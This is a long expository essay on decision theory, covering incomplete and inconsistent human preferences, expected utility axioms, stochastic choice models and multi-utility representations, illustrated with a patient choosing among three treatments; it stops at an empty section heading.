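# Modelling inconsistent and incomplete human preferences, and what this means for asking people what they want

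## The standard model of preference and the ways people depart from it

Decision theory studies how people choose among options and how they ought to choose. Most of the economists, psychologists and philosophers who use it start by assuming that a person can compare any two options, and that these comparisons form a single ranking from best to worst. In practice, people hesitate when asked what they want, and they may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. Theorists have competing explanations for such answers, and the differences matter to anyone who has to find out what another person wants and act on it.

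### From rankings to numbers

A person's preference relation, written ≽, holds between options A and B (A ≽ B) when the person ranks A at least as high as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) derives the other basic notions from this one. The person strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them if both hold. If neither holds, A and B are incomparable for that person.

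The standard model rests on two assumptions about the relation, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both, so no two options are incomparable. Transitivity means that anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.

Indifference and incomparability can feel alike to the person choosing, but a small improvement to one option will often distinguish them. A shopper who is indifferent between two tins of tomatoes takes whichever is a penny cheaper. Somebody torn between a job near their ageing parents and a better job abroad may well stay torn after the foreign employer adds fifty pounds to the salary. This could not happen if they were indifferent between the two original jobs, because they prefer the job abroad with the extra fifty pounds to the same job without it,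 and by transitivity they would have to prefer it to the job at home too.

A utility function gives each option a number, u(A), such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) is at least as large as u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 represents the same preferences as 100, 7, 0. In *A survey on non conventional Preference Modeling*, Tsoukiàs and Vincke state the classic result that a utility function exists if a person's preferences over a countable set of options are complete and transitive. Conversely, a person whose preferences fit a single utility function must be able to rank every pair of options, because any two numbers can be compared. A single utility function therefore cannot represent incomplete preferences.

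### The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern

Decisions that involve risk require more than a ranking of outcomes. To weigh a good chance of a modest benefit against a poor chance of a large one, a person needs some idea of how much better one outcome is than another. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey with pointing out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than just their order. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

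Their example is of someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. This person chooses between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to contain tea or milk. Choosing the coffee shows that they prefer coffee to milk more strongly than they prefer tea to coffee. Varying the probability of tea makes the measurement exact. If milk has a utility of 0 and tea a utility of 1, the utility of coffee is the probability of tea at which the person is indifferent between the gamble and the coffee. If that probability is 70 per cent, the utility of coffee is 0.7.

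The general result, which von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, derive from a short list of axioms, concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

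U(lottery) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … ,

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. On every permitted scale coffee sits seven tenths of the way from milk to tea.

The first axioms are completeness and transitivity. Others govern mixing. If v is better than u, then any chance of getting v in place of u is better than u for certain. If w lies between u and v, then a mixture of u with a small enough chance of v is worse than w, however good v is. Under the remaining axioms, it makes no difference in what order the parts of a lottery are listed, or whether chance operates in one stage or in two with the same overall probabilities. The modern version that Tsoukiàs and Vincke give is shorter. It requires a complete and transitive ranking, a continuity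 condition, and a condition now known as independence, under which anyone who prefers lottery m to lottery n also prefers m mixed with any third lottery to n mixed with that lottery in the same proportion.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern pointed out limits to their theorem. It covers one person at a time and gives no way to compare one person's utility with another's. It doesn't account for any pleasure a person takes in gambling itself. Nor do the utilities explain why a person prefers tea, because they only summarise preferences the person already has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern admitted that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which calculating with expected values is legitimate.

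### The doubt about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also doubted their first axiom, completeness. They begin by accepting "for the moment" that a person has a clear preference between any two imagined events, but soon concede that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither say which of two alternatives is preferable nor say that they are equally desirable. They call the frequency of such cases "a question of fact" and say it deserves further study. When they justify the axioms one by one, they describe transitivity as plausible and generally accepted, but they say only that it is customary to assume completeness.

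Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended the completeness axiom partly by arguing that their critics needed it too. Economists who avoided numerical utility worked with indifference curves, which join the bundles of goods a person likes equally well, and these also require completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also sketched an alternative. If the axiom is weakened so that *at most* one of "better", "worse" and "equal" holds between two options, a mathematical theory is still possible, but utility becomes a vector with several dimensions. They thought this was more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it further.

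The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a parallel theory of utility that does not assume completeness in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, inaccurate as a description of life and hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose (quoted in Karni and Vierø, 2020, *Comparative Incompleteness*).

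Defenders of the completeness axiom have often replied that people do eventually make choices. This is a fair point about behaviour, but *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) distinguishes a theory of consistent choice from a theory of tastes, and argues that it would be strange for a theory of tastes to leave out indecision when everyone recognises it in themselves. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), citing work by Mandler, similarly distinguishes psychological preference, the person's actual evaluation, which is naturally incomplete, from revealed preference, which an observer infers from choices and which is complete. If "A ≽ B" just means that the person took A when B was available, then anyone who always takes something has complete preferences, and the axiom is safe because it no longer concerns what the person thinks.

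### Three departures

People depart from the standard model in three ways that are easy to confuse, because each can lead someone to say "I'm not sure".

In some cases the person cannot rank the two options. The choice between the job near ageing parents and the job abroad may be like this. The person knows all the relevant facts and has thought about them for weeks, but still has no common measure for time with their parents and a career. *Preferences* gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. It also distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that cannot be closed from gaps that the person could close in several ways, where nothing determines in advance which way they will choose.

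In other cases the person ranks the options readily enough, but the rankings contradict one another. Take a shopper with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 beats box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other balls seem equally good. Box 2 beats box 3 on the green ball, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue. Each judgement is sensible taken alone, and together they form a circle. Circles can be expensive. A stamp collector with preferences of this shape who will pay ten cents for each improvement can pay thirty cents and go home with the stamp they brought. (The argument needs the collector to find some sum worth paying at every step, whatever they have already paid.)

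A person may also have a ranking without knowing it. Suppose a tenant thinks the first flat was nicer than the second, and the second nicer than the third. If the estate agent asks about the first and the third, the tenant may hesitate, because they have never compared the two directly. But their existing judgements already imply a single answer, that the first is nicer, which observation, introspection or a little logic will reveal.

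These cases have different remedies. More thought helps the tenant, but it may not help the person with the two jobs, who has already thought about the choice. The shopper has to give up at least one of three judgements that all seemed right.

### Why one choice settles so little

An observer who sees a single choice cannot tell whether the person had a firm preference, could not rank the options, or would have reached the opposite answer by thinking a little longer. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) explains this by "decisional inescapability", meaning that choices may have to be made whether or not the person has finished judging. For example, if a job offer expires on Friday, all three people might accept the same job by then, and the record would show only that they accepted it.

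Forced choice, which rules out answers such as "equal" or "I cannot say", can also make incomplete preferences look inconsistent. In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) describe a person with two relations. The first holds the rankings the person is sure of, which are transitive but may not cover every pair of options. The second holds what the person picks when made to choose between two options, so it covers every pair but may contain cycles. For example, a student who cannot rank law, music and farming might, when made to choose between them two at a time, pick law over music, music over farming and farming over law. An observer who saw only these picks would conclude that the student's preferences were contradictory, although the student had no settled preference among the three.

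Watching the same person choose many times helps, but only to a degree. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, consider someone who picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. This person cannot be breaking ties at random, because x would then be exactly as good as both y and z, while y is better than z. They think it more reasonable that the person cannot compare x with either of the others. But someone who can rank all three options at every moment would make the same choices if they always liked y slightly more than z and their liking for x swung between very high and very low on alternate days. Ok and Tserenjigmid present their tests as necessary conditions, which can rule out an explanation but cannot prove it, and they set aside shifting tastes and plain mistakes.

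### A patient and three treatments

Karni and Vierø open with a medical example. One treatment is expected to add 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality, and another is expected to add 15 years at 90 per cent. They remark that a person might find it hard to express a clear preference between the two. A slightly richer example has three treatments, each scored for longevity and for independence, the ability to live without daily help. Higher scores are better.

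Suppose the patient's utility for a treatment is w × longevity + (1 − w) × independence, where the weight w is between 0 and 1. Surgery then has utility 4 + 4w and Drug has utility 7 − 2w, so Surgery is better exactly when w is greater than 0.5. After thinking about it, the patient can say only that w is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Treatment | Longevity | Independence | Utility if w = 0.4 | Utility if w = 0.5 | Utility if w = 0.6 |
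|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 8 | 4 | 5.60 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| Drug | 5 | 7 | 6.20 | 6.00 | 5.80 |
| Combined | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.84 | 5.95 | 6.06 |

The weight w sets the rate at which the patient would trade independence for longevity. At w = 0.5, the patient would give up one point of independence for one point of longevity. At 0.6 they would give up one and a half points, and at 0.4 only two thirds of a point. The formula also assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of the other, an assumption that Tsoukiàs and Vincke warn about and some patients would reject outright. Combined is a compromise that doesn't come first at any value of w. It comes closest at 0.5, where it falls short by 0.05, and it comes second at either end of the patient's range.

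All three departures fit what the patient said. Perhaps w is 0.53 and the patient has not worked it out. Perhaps the patient's values determine only the range. Or the patient may lean towards 0.55 when thinking of the grandchildren and 0.45 when thinking of a nursing home, and rank the treatments in opposite orders within the hour. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) distinguish incomparability in the preferences themselves from a model builder's lack of information about them. A doctor who has heard only "between 0.4 and 0.6" lacks information in all three cases.

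What someone acting for this patient, such as a daughter or a surgeon, should ask and may conclude from the answer depends partly on their aim. Cailloux and Destercke separate models that predict what a person will choose from models of how the person ought to choose, by standards that may include the person's own on careful reflection. A good prediction of which box the patient will tick on a form is not by itself a reason to operate.

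It depends also on what lies behind the patient's answer, and here there are five main views.

- The patient has a complete preference with a definite w, and the answers waver because of random error or fluctuation, which a stochastic choice model captures by giving each treatment a probability that the patient will choose it.
- The patient cannot rank Surgery and Drug at all, and the right description is a set of utility functions, as in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, with one function here for each w in the range.
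- The patient holds several rankings at once, each definite, and they conflict.
- The patient had no preference between the treatments until somebody asked, and forms one while answering, so that the way of asking helps to shape it.
- The patient's preference changes over time, or the patient discovers it only by living with the result.

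## Complete preferences observed with noise

When a person's answers waver, economists have usually assumed that the person has a complete ranking of the options and attributed the variation to chance, either in the measurement or in the person. Similarly, two readings of a patient's blood pressure rarely agree, partly because of the cuff and partly because of the patient, but doctors still assume there is a blood pressure to measure.

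People often change their answer when they face the same choice again. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between two lotteries in each of 18 pairs, presenting each pair eleven times within an hour. For the twelve pairs at the centre of the study, students gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42 per cent of cases. Every student wavered on at least one pair, so a theory with no room for error would fail for all 115.

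Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people who judge which of two stimuli is greater make more mistakes, and take longer, when the two are close. Choices between lotteries show the same pattern. This is what we would expect if people compared two definite values with an imperfect instrument, and it is probably the best reason to take the noise view seriously. Because of this pattern, how often a person picks A over B also carries information about how much better A is.

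### Four models of chance

The logit model is the easiest to work with. It gives the probability that a person picks A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s)),

where the scale s sets how noisy the choices are. With s = 1, options of equal utility get 50 per cent each, a difference of one unit gives 73 per cent, and a difference of three gives 95. In a larger menu, the person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/s). The randomness stands for small errors in weighing up the options, which matter most when the options are close. For choices between two options, the formula also goes by the name of Bradley–Terry.

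Logit belongs to a much larger family. In a random utility model, each option's utility receives a random addition ε at the moment of choice, and the person takes the option with the highest total:

P(A over B) = Pr(u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B)).

The ε may stand for a misreading, a mood, or a consideration the observer cannot see. When researchers pool many people's answers, it also includes the differences between those people. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used normally distributed errors in 1927, while errors with a Gumbel distribution give the logit model. In its simplest version, each model uses additive noise, meaning that every option's utility gets an independent error from the same distribution, so only the difference in utility affects the odds.

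In the random preference model, the person draws a whole utility function afresh for each choice and then follows it without error. If a weight w describes the utility function, as it does for the patient choosing a treatment, then

P(A over B) = Pr(u_w(A) > u_w(B)), with w random.

Here the randomness represents a real change in what the person cares about at that moment. This is also formally a random utility model, but the errors are correlated across treatments, since a draw of w = 0.58 favours every treatment that is strong on longevity.

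The tremble model is the crudest. The person picks the best option with probability 1 − t and chooses uniformly at random from the menu with probability t. With two options, they therefore pick the better one with probability 1 − t/2, however much better it is. The tremble represents slips, such as a lapse of attention or pressing the wrong button.

The three treatments show how much these models differ. At w = 0.5, Surgery and Drug both have utility 6.00. Suppose the hospital improves Surgery slightly, so that its independence score rises from 4 to 4.2 and its utility at w = 0.5 rises to 6.10. The improved operation scores higher on independence and the same on longevity, so it dominates the old one, and no value of w below 1 could favour the old one.

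| Model | Surgery over Drug | Improved Surgery over Drug | Improved Surgery over old Surgery | Combined, from the original three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (w = 0.5, s = 1) | 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 32% |
| Random preference (w uniform from 0.4 to 0.6) | 50% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| Tremble (w = 0.5, t = 0.1) | 50% | 95% | 95% | 3% |

Under logit, the patient chooses the old operation over a strictly better one 47.5 per cent of the time. Reducing the noise to s = 0.02 makes the patient choose the improved operation over the old one 99 per cent of the time, but also over Drug 99 per cent of the time, because both utility differences are 0.10. No model with additive noise can separate an easy comparison from a hard one if their utility differences are equal. The random preference model does separate them, because the patient always chooses the improved operation over the old one but chooses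 it over Drug only when w is above about 0.483, which covers 59 per cent of the range.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) make the corresponding complaint about lotteries in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. A person whose utilities are subject to additive noise may choose a lottery that is plainly worse than the alternative, whereas a person who draws an expected utility function at random never will. Defenders of logit can reply that people notice plain dominance and that analysts should treat such pairs separately. That is sensible, but it means accepting that the errors depend on more than utility.

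### A paradox that noise can produce

Holders of the noise view make the ambitious claim that some famous violations of decision theory are nothing but noise. The test case has been the common ratio effect. In one version from the Zurich experiment, people choose between 16 francs for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 21 francs. They also choose between a 25 per cent chance of 16 francs and a 20 per cent chance of 21, which is the first pair with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory this division cannot matter, so anyone who takes the safer option in one pair must take it in the other. Many people instead take the certain money in the first pair and the riskier lottery in the second. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, 80 per cent took the certain money, and 65 per cent took the riskier lottery once the odds were lower.

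Additive noise can produce part of this pattern in a person whose preferences obey expected utility theory. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, while the noise stays the same size. If the certain money is better by one unit and s = 1, the person takes it 73 per cent of the time. In the second pair the difference is a quarter of a unit, and the person takes the safer lottery 56 per cent of the time. An experimenter who compared the two frequencies would report a common ratio effect, although the person's utility function is the same in both pairs.

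McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking participants to state amounts of money instead of making choices. In the Zurich example, a participant would state what certain sum is as good as an 80 per cent chance of 21 francs, and then what sum, won with a 25 per cent chance, is as good as a 20 per cent chance of 21 francs. Expected utility theory requires the same sum both times. Among 900 online participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two sums. They also gave the same participants ordinary paired choices, and showed that noise could generate the common ratio effect in people who had no underlying preference for it.

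Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute both the diagnosis and the cure. Their objection to the diagnosis is that additive noise is a strange way to represent a believer in expected utility, because once the errors are in place the utilities that guide each choice almost never have the expected utility form. If the person draws an expected utility function at random instead, dividing both probabilities by four changes nothing, since

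Pr(u(16) > 0.8u(21)) = Pr(0.25u(16) > 0.2u(21)),

whatever the distribution of u (with the utility of winning nothing set at zero). A fall from 73 to 56 per cent would then count against the theory after all.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object to the valuation test on mathematical grounds. If the noise is in utility, converting utility into money stretches some errors more than others, by an amount that depends on how risk-averse the person is. They prove that an expected utility maximiser with additive noise could report almost any two average sums. A second version of the test counts how often one sum exceeds the other, and its result depends on how the errors in the two answers are correlated.

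They prefer a stricter test of paired choices, which counts a common ratio effect only when the majority choice changes. The person in the logit example shows no effect by this test, because 73 and 56 per cent are both above half. In a collection of 143 earlier studies, about 79 per cent show some fall in the safer option's share, but by the stricter test 41 per cent show the effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. In the experiments of McGranaghan and colleagues, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10 per cent of cases.

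The choice of stakes may explain much of that gap. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's rival to expected utility theory, in which people distort probabilities. This person changed choices in the predicted direction in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. In all 383, the certain sum was within 20 per cent of the gamble's average payout. Earlier experiments had mainly used stakes in that range, while McGranaghan and colleagues had used a wider range.

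But the majority choice can switch even if no individual's preference does. Suppose two thirds of a population prefer the safer option in both pairs. They always take the certain money, but they are so unsure about the second pair that they take the safer lottery only half the time. The remaining third always take the risk. The population then chooses the safer option 67 per cent of the time in the first pair and 33 per cent in the second. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a test which allows for every such mixture can detect hardly anything. In 10,000 simulated experiments with prospect theory choices, that kind of test rejected expected utility 3 times, while theirs rejected it 9,727 times. This is a good argument about statistical power, but it doesn't rule out the mixture in any given experiment.

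Repeated choices by the same individual avoid the problem of mixtures, which is why the Zurich students answered each question eleven times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also timed the answers. They infer that a student prefers A to B only if, for every length of time t, the student picked A within t seconds at least as often as B. A bare majority is not enough. One student took the riskier lottery in 6 of 11 repetitions, but the response times did not meet the condition, so they infer no preference from those choices. When the condition holds, A has the higher utility in every model that fits the data, within a wide class that allows any utilities and any distribution of errors averaging zero.

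The condition held in 89 per cent of cases. In the three tests of the common ratio effect, among students whose preferences the condition revealed for both pairs, between 52 and 65 per cent preferred the riskier lottery at low odds, but only 9 to 14 per cent preferred the riskier lottery when the alternative was certain money. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that noise could have produced the earlier choice data, but conclude that it could not have produced theirs.

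Noise around an expected utility function therefore probably doesn't explain the effect completely. McGranaghan and colleagues now map where the effect appears, and in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026) they report regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains. But the dispute is over the independence condition. A student who prefers certain money in one pair and the riskier lottery in the other can still rank all four options, and the response-time method gives researchers who take the noise view a better way to recover that ranking.

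### Choices against valuations

A second anomaly bears more directly on whether people have stable preferences. Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to choose between two bets, one with a good chance of a moderate prize and one with a small chance of a large prize, and to put a price on each. People tend to choose the safer bet, yet many of them put a higher price on the riskier one. Many researchers took these preference reversals as evidence that people have no underlying preference for the two questions to measure.

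O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this does not follow. They require only that if someone with a stable preference chooses the safer bet more than half the time, they also value it higher more than half the time. The two frequencies need not be equal, because naming a price may be noisier than choosing. Suppose half of a population chooses the safer bet every time and values it higher 60 per cent of the time, while the other half chooses it 40 per cent of the time and values it higher 10 per cent of the time. Everyone meets the requirement, but the population as a whole chooses the safer bet 70 per cent of the time and values it higher only 35 per cent of the time.

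O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more from two recent studies. In about 70 to 80 per cent of them, the safer option did better in choices than in valuations, as expected from the literature. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

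That figure is less impressive than it looks, because even those strictest assumptions permit half of all possible pairs of frequencies. The 424 recent experiments allow a sharper test, since the same people made the choices and gave the valuations. Assuming that preferences and errors are both normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues reject stability in about 80 per cent of 84 groupings of these data. Choices show more risk aversion than valuations in about half of the groupings and less in the other half, depending on the kind of lottery, so the failures do not consistently run in the familiar direction. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that a rejection might reflect a wrong assumption about the distributions rather than a failure of stability. Still, the noise view does worse here when the data are better.

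### Practice and near-consistency

If wavering is error around a fixed ranking, practice might reduce it, even without feedback. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested this by showing 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, five times each. Participants could avoid or postpone a choice at a small expected cost, so nobody had to make up a preference.

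In the last round, 57.5 per cent of the participants chose as if they were following a single strict ranking, and 40 per cent chose as if they were maximising expected utility. Both shares had nearly doubled since the first round, and participants were choosing faster. If the ranking may include ties, about a quarter of participants followed a single ranking through all 75 decisions, and roughly half of these revealed at least one tie. So some apparent inconsistency may be indifference. But this explanation can be overused. Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning by Davidson and Marschak that calling every inconsistency a tie would "probably make indifference all-pervasive".

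The convergence supports the noise view, since a stable ranking with shrinking errors would produce it. But people who had no ranking at the start could also produce it, by settling on an answer and remembering it. Two other results fit the noise view less well. Over 40 per cent of participants still failed to follow a strict ranking in the last round. Postponed choices were rare, but they did not become rarer with practice, and they clustered in the menus where the comparison was hard.

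Other evidence concerns the size of people's errors. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three possible states of the world. Participants knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds were split between the other two. Each person made many choices at widely varying prices.

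The analysis is based on a score devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose that a person with £100 buys portfolio X when Y would have cost £95, and on another day, again with £100, buys Y when X would have cost £90. The first purchase implies that the person prefers X to Y, and the second implies the reverse. If both budgets had been just over 5 per cent smaller, the person could not have afforded Y on the first day, and the choices would not have conflicted. The person therefore scores 0.95, and the 0.05 shortfall can be read as the share of the budget that inconsistency may have wasted. A score of 1 means that some utility function fits every choice.

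Only 20 of the 154 people, or 13 per cent, scored a perfect 1, and nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly. Yet 68 per cent scored above 0.9 on a stricter version of the score, which also requires the utility function to respect the known odds. For expected utility, with all three states treated as equally likely, 29 per cent scored above 0.9. Dembo and colleagues compared these results with their earlier experiment, in which participants knew all three probabilities, and found much the same distribution of scores for basic consistency and for expected utility. Not knowing all the odds had therefore not made people noticeably less coherent.

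Most people, then, choose almost as if they had a complete ranking, at least when dividing money among securities. It is less certain that they have one, because somebody who had no idea how to compare risky portfolios could score a perfect 1 for basic consistency by buying equal amounts of all three securities every time. The participants also had to pick a portfolio from every budget. All the payoffs were in money, whereas the patient faces a different kind of difficulty in weighing years of life against independence.

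### What a frequency leaves open

Suppose the patient is asked many times and picks Surgery over Drug half the time. The patient may be indifferent, unable to rank the two, or deliberately choosing at random. Or their w may alternate from day to day between 0.45 and 0.55.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from incomparability in one person at one moment, but it is less helpful with choice frequencies. If Surgery's independence score rises to 4.2, an indifferent patient should choose it almost every time, provided the noise is small. A patient who cannot rank the treatments may still choose it 50 per cent of the time. But a patient who alternates between 0.45 and 0.55, and has a complete ranking each day, also stays at exactly 50 per cent, because Surgery still loses to Drug at 0.45 after the improvement and already beat it at 0.55 before.

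Random utility also permits choices that violate the mildest stochastic version of transitivity, which requires that if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. Suppose the student choosing among law, music and farming has three equally likely moods. They rank the options law, music, farming in the first mood; music, farming, law in the second; and farming, law, music in the third. Each ranking is transitive, but overall the student picks law over music, music over farming, and farming over law, each two thirds of the time. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) examined data from two well-known experiments with 26 subjects in all, and found that 4 people violated the condition although their choices fitted a random utility model.

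Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that a person whose choices fit a random utility model is not necessarily rational. Their example is a politician who is equally likely to take a staunch Republican position or a socialist one each time someone asks about the same issue. A random utility model describes this politician perfectly, but most voters would call the politician inconsistent.

To compare people's rationality more exactly, Ok and Tserenjigmid fix a threshold λ between 0 and 1. An option counts as acceptable in a menu if the person picks it at least λ times as often as the option they pick most from that menu. The person passes at that threshold if a single transitive preference relation, possibly incomplete, accounts for the acceptable options in every menu. One person is at least as rational as another if the first passes at every threshold where the second does. By this measure, choices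 that follow the logit model are as rational as possible, while those that follow some random utility models are as irrational as possible.

Under this comparison, neither of two people with different rates of trembling ranks above the other, so Ok and Tserenjigmid use a numerical index to compare them. More trembles lower the score when trembles are rare but raise it when they are very common, because a person who picks every option equally often looks just like someone who is indifferent between them all.

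If w varies evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the patient picks Combined over Surgery 41 per cent of the time and over Drug 42 per cent of the time, but never picks it when all three treatments are available. At any threshold up to about 0.7, Combined is therefore acceptable in both pairs but unacceptable in the full menu. No single preference relation can account for this, so the patient fails the test. A patient who follows the logit model passes, even though they choose the old operation over the improved one 47.5 per cent of the time.

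## Options that cannot be ranked

A patient who still wavers between Surgery and Drug after weeks of thought may have no underlying ranking of the two, rather than a ranking obscured by noise. Economists who allow for this drop the completeness axiom and keep as much of the rest of expected utility theory as they can. In their models, a person may rank many pairs of options firmly and other pairs not at all.

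### From one utility function to many

Aumann kept a single utility function but required less of it. If the person prefers lottery p to lottery q, p must have the higher expected utility, and if the person is indifferent, the two expected utilities must be equal. If the person has no ranking, the function may put the lotteries in either order. For the patient whose weight on longevity, w, lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the utilities at w = 0.5 meet these conditions. Someone who maximises them on the patient's behalf will never pick a treatment that the patient ranks below another one on offer. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, regards this as the main merit of Aumann's approach.

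But the function also ranks options that the patient does not rank. At w = 0.5, Surgery ties with Drug, and Combined falls 0.05 short of both. An observer who had only these numbers could not tell that the patient accepts none of the three comparisons. In 1964 Aumann published a correction because one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the preference, or if the continuity axiom is stronger.

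Dubra and colleagues recover the whole preference by using a set U of utility functions:

p ≽ q exactly when, whichever u we take from U, E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u),

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of lottery p under the function u. This is a multi-utility representation. The patient ranks one treatment at least as high as another exactly when its utility is at least as high for every w from 0.4 to 0.6. If the order depends on w, the patient has no ranking of the two.

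Dubra and colleagues drop only the completeness axiom. They keep transitivity and independence, and slightly strengthen continuity. Their version requires that if a person ranks each lottery in one convergent sequence at least as high as its counterpart in another, the person also ranks the first sequence's limit at least as high as the second's. They prove the theorem for prizes that form a compact set, such as sums of money between a fixed minimum and maximum, and leave the general case open.

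Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preference. The patient's utilities are linear in w, so a treatment that is ahead at both 0.4 and 0.6 is ahead everywhere in between. The two functions at those endpoints therefore represent the preference just as well as the infinitely many functions for the whole range, so the number of functions in U is not the number of opinions the person holds.

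### Doubt about the odds

A person can also know exactly what they want and still be unable to rank two options, because they do not know how likely each is to deliver it. Suppose Surgery has a utility of 8 if it succeeds and 3 if it fails, while Drug has a certain utility of 6. Surgery is then better if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the patient can say only that the chance is between 50 and 70 per cent, the two treatments are incomparable.

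Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, gives a theory of such cases, which he had first circulated in 1986. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley uses one utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions:

f ≻ g if and only if E_π[u(f)] > E_π[u(g)] for every π in Π.

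Here f and g are actions whose results depend on how the world turns out, and ≻ means strict preference. Bewley keeps transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. He drops completeness only where probabilities are unknown, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still holds in full for lotteries with known probabilities.

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) allow for both kinds of doubt. Karni and Vierø state the resulting formula as

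f ≻ g if and only if Σ π(s)U(f(s)) > Σ π(s)U(g(s)) for every π in Π and every U in 𝒰,

where the sums run over the possible states of the world s, and 𝒰 is a set of utility functions. If 𝒰 contains a single function, this reduces to Bewley's formula. If Π contains a single distribution, only the doubt about tastes remains.

| Theory | Utility functions | Probabilities | Where completeness still holds |
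|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | One | One, known | Everywhere |
| Dubra and colleagues | Many | One, known | Not assumed |
| Bewley | One | Many | Where the odds are known |
| Galaabaatar and Karni | Many | Many | Not assumed |

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two kinds of doubt indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. The distinction matters in practice because a larger clinical trial might narrow the range for Surgery's chance of success but would give the patient no information about w. Karni and Vierø show how to measure the doubt about beliefs separately. A researcher offers the patient a choice between a prize if the operation succeeds and the same prize with a stated probability r. The patient cannot rank these offers for any r between 0.5 and 0.7, and the width of that range, 0.2, measures the indecisiveness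 in the patient's beliefs. In Galaabaatar and Karni's model, the width does not depend on the size of the prize or the patient's attitude to risk.

The strict inequality in the last two formulas matters when two options tie at an extreme weight. Suppose a patient has ruled out no weights, so w can be anything from 0 to 1, and is comparing Surgery with the improved version, whose independence score is 4.2 instead of 4. At w = 1 independence has no weight, so the two operations tie. A rule that requires strictly higher utility at every w therefore leaves them unranked. Under the rule of Dubra and colleagues, the patient prefers the improved version because it is never worse and is better at every w below 1.

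All these theories preserve transitivity by requiring unanimity. The opposite rule counts A as at least as good as B if it is so under *some* probability in the set. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, explain that this rule satisfies completeness but violates transitivity. The same happens with weights. Old Surgery would be at least as good as Drug (at w = 0.6), and Drug at least as good as improved Surgery (at w = 0.4), but at no weight in the patient's range is old Surgery at least as good as improved Surgery. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, begin with independence alone and show how the representation becomes more specific as they add continuity, completeness and transitivity one by one.

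### The small-improvement test

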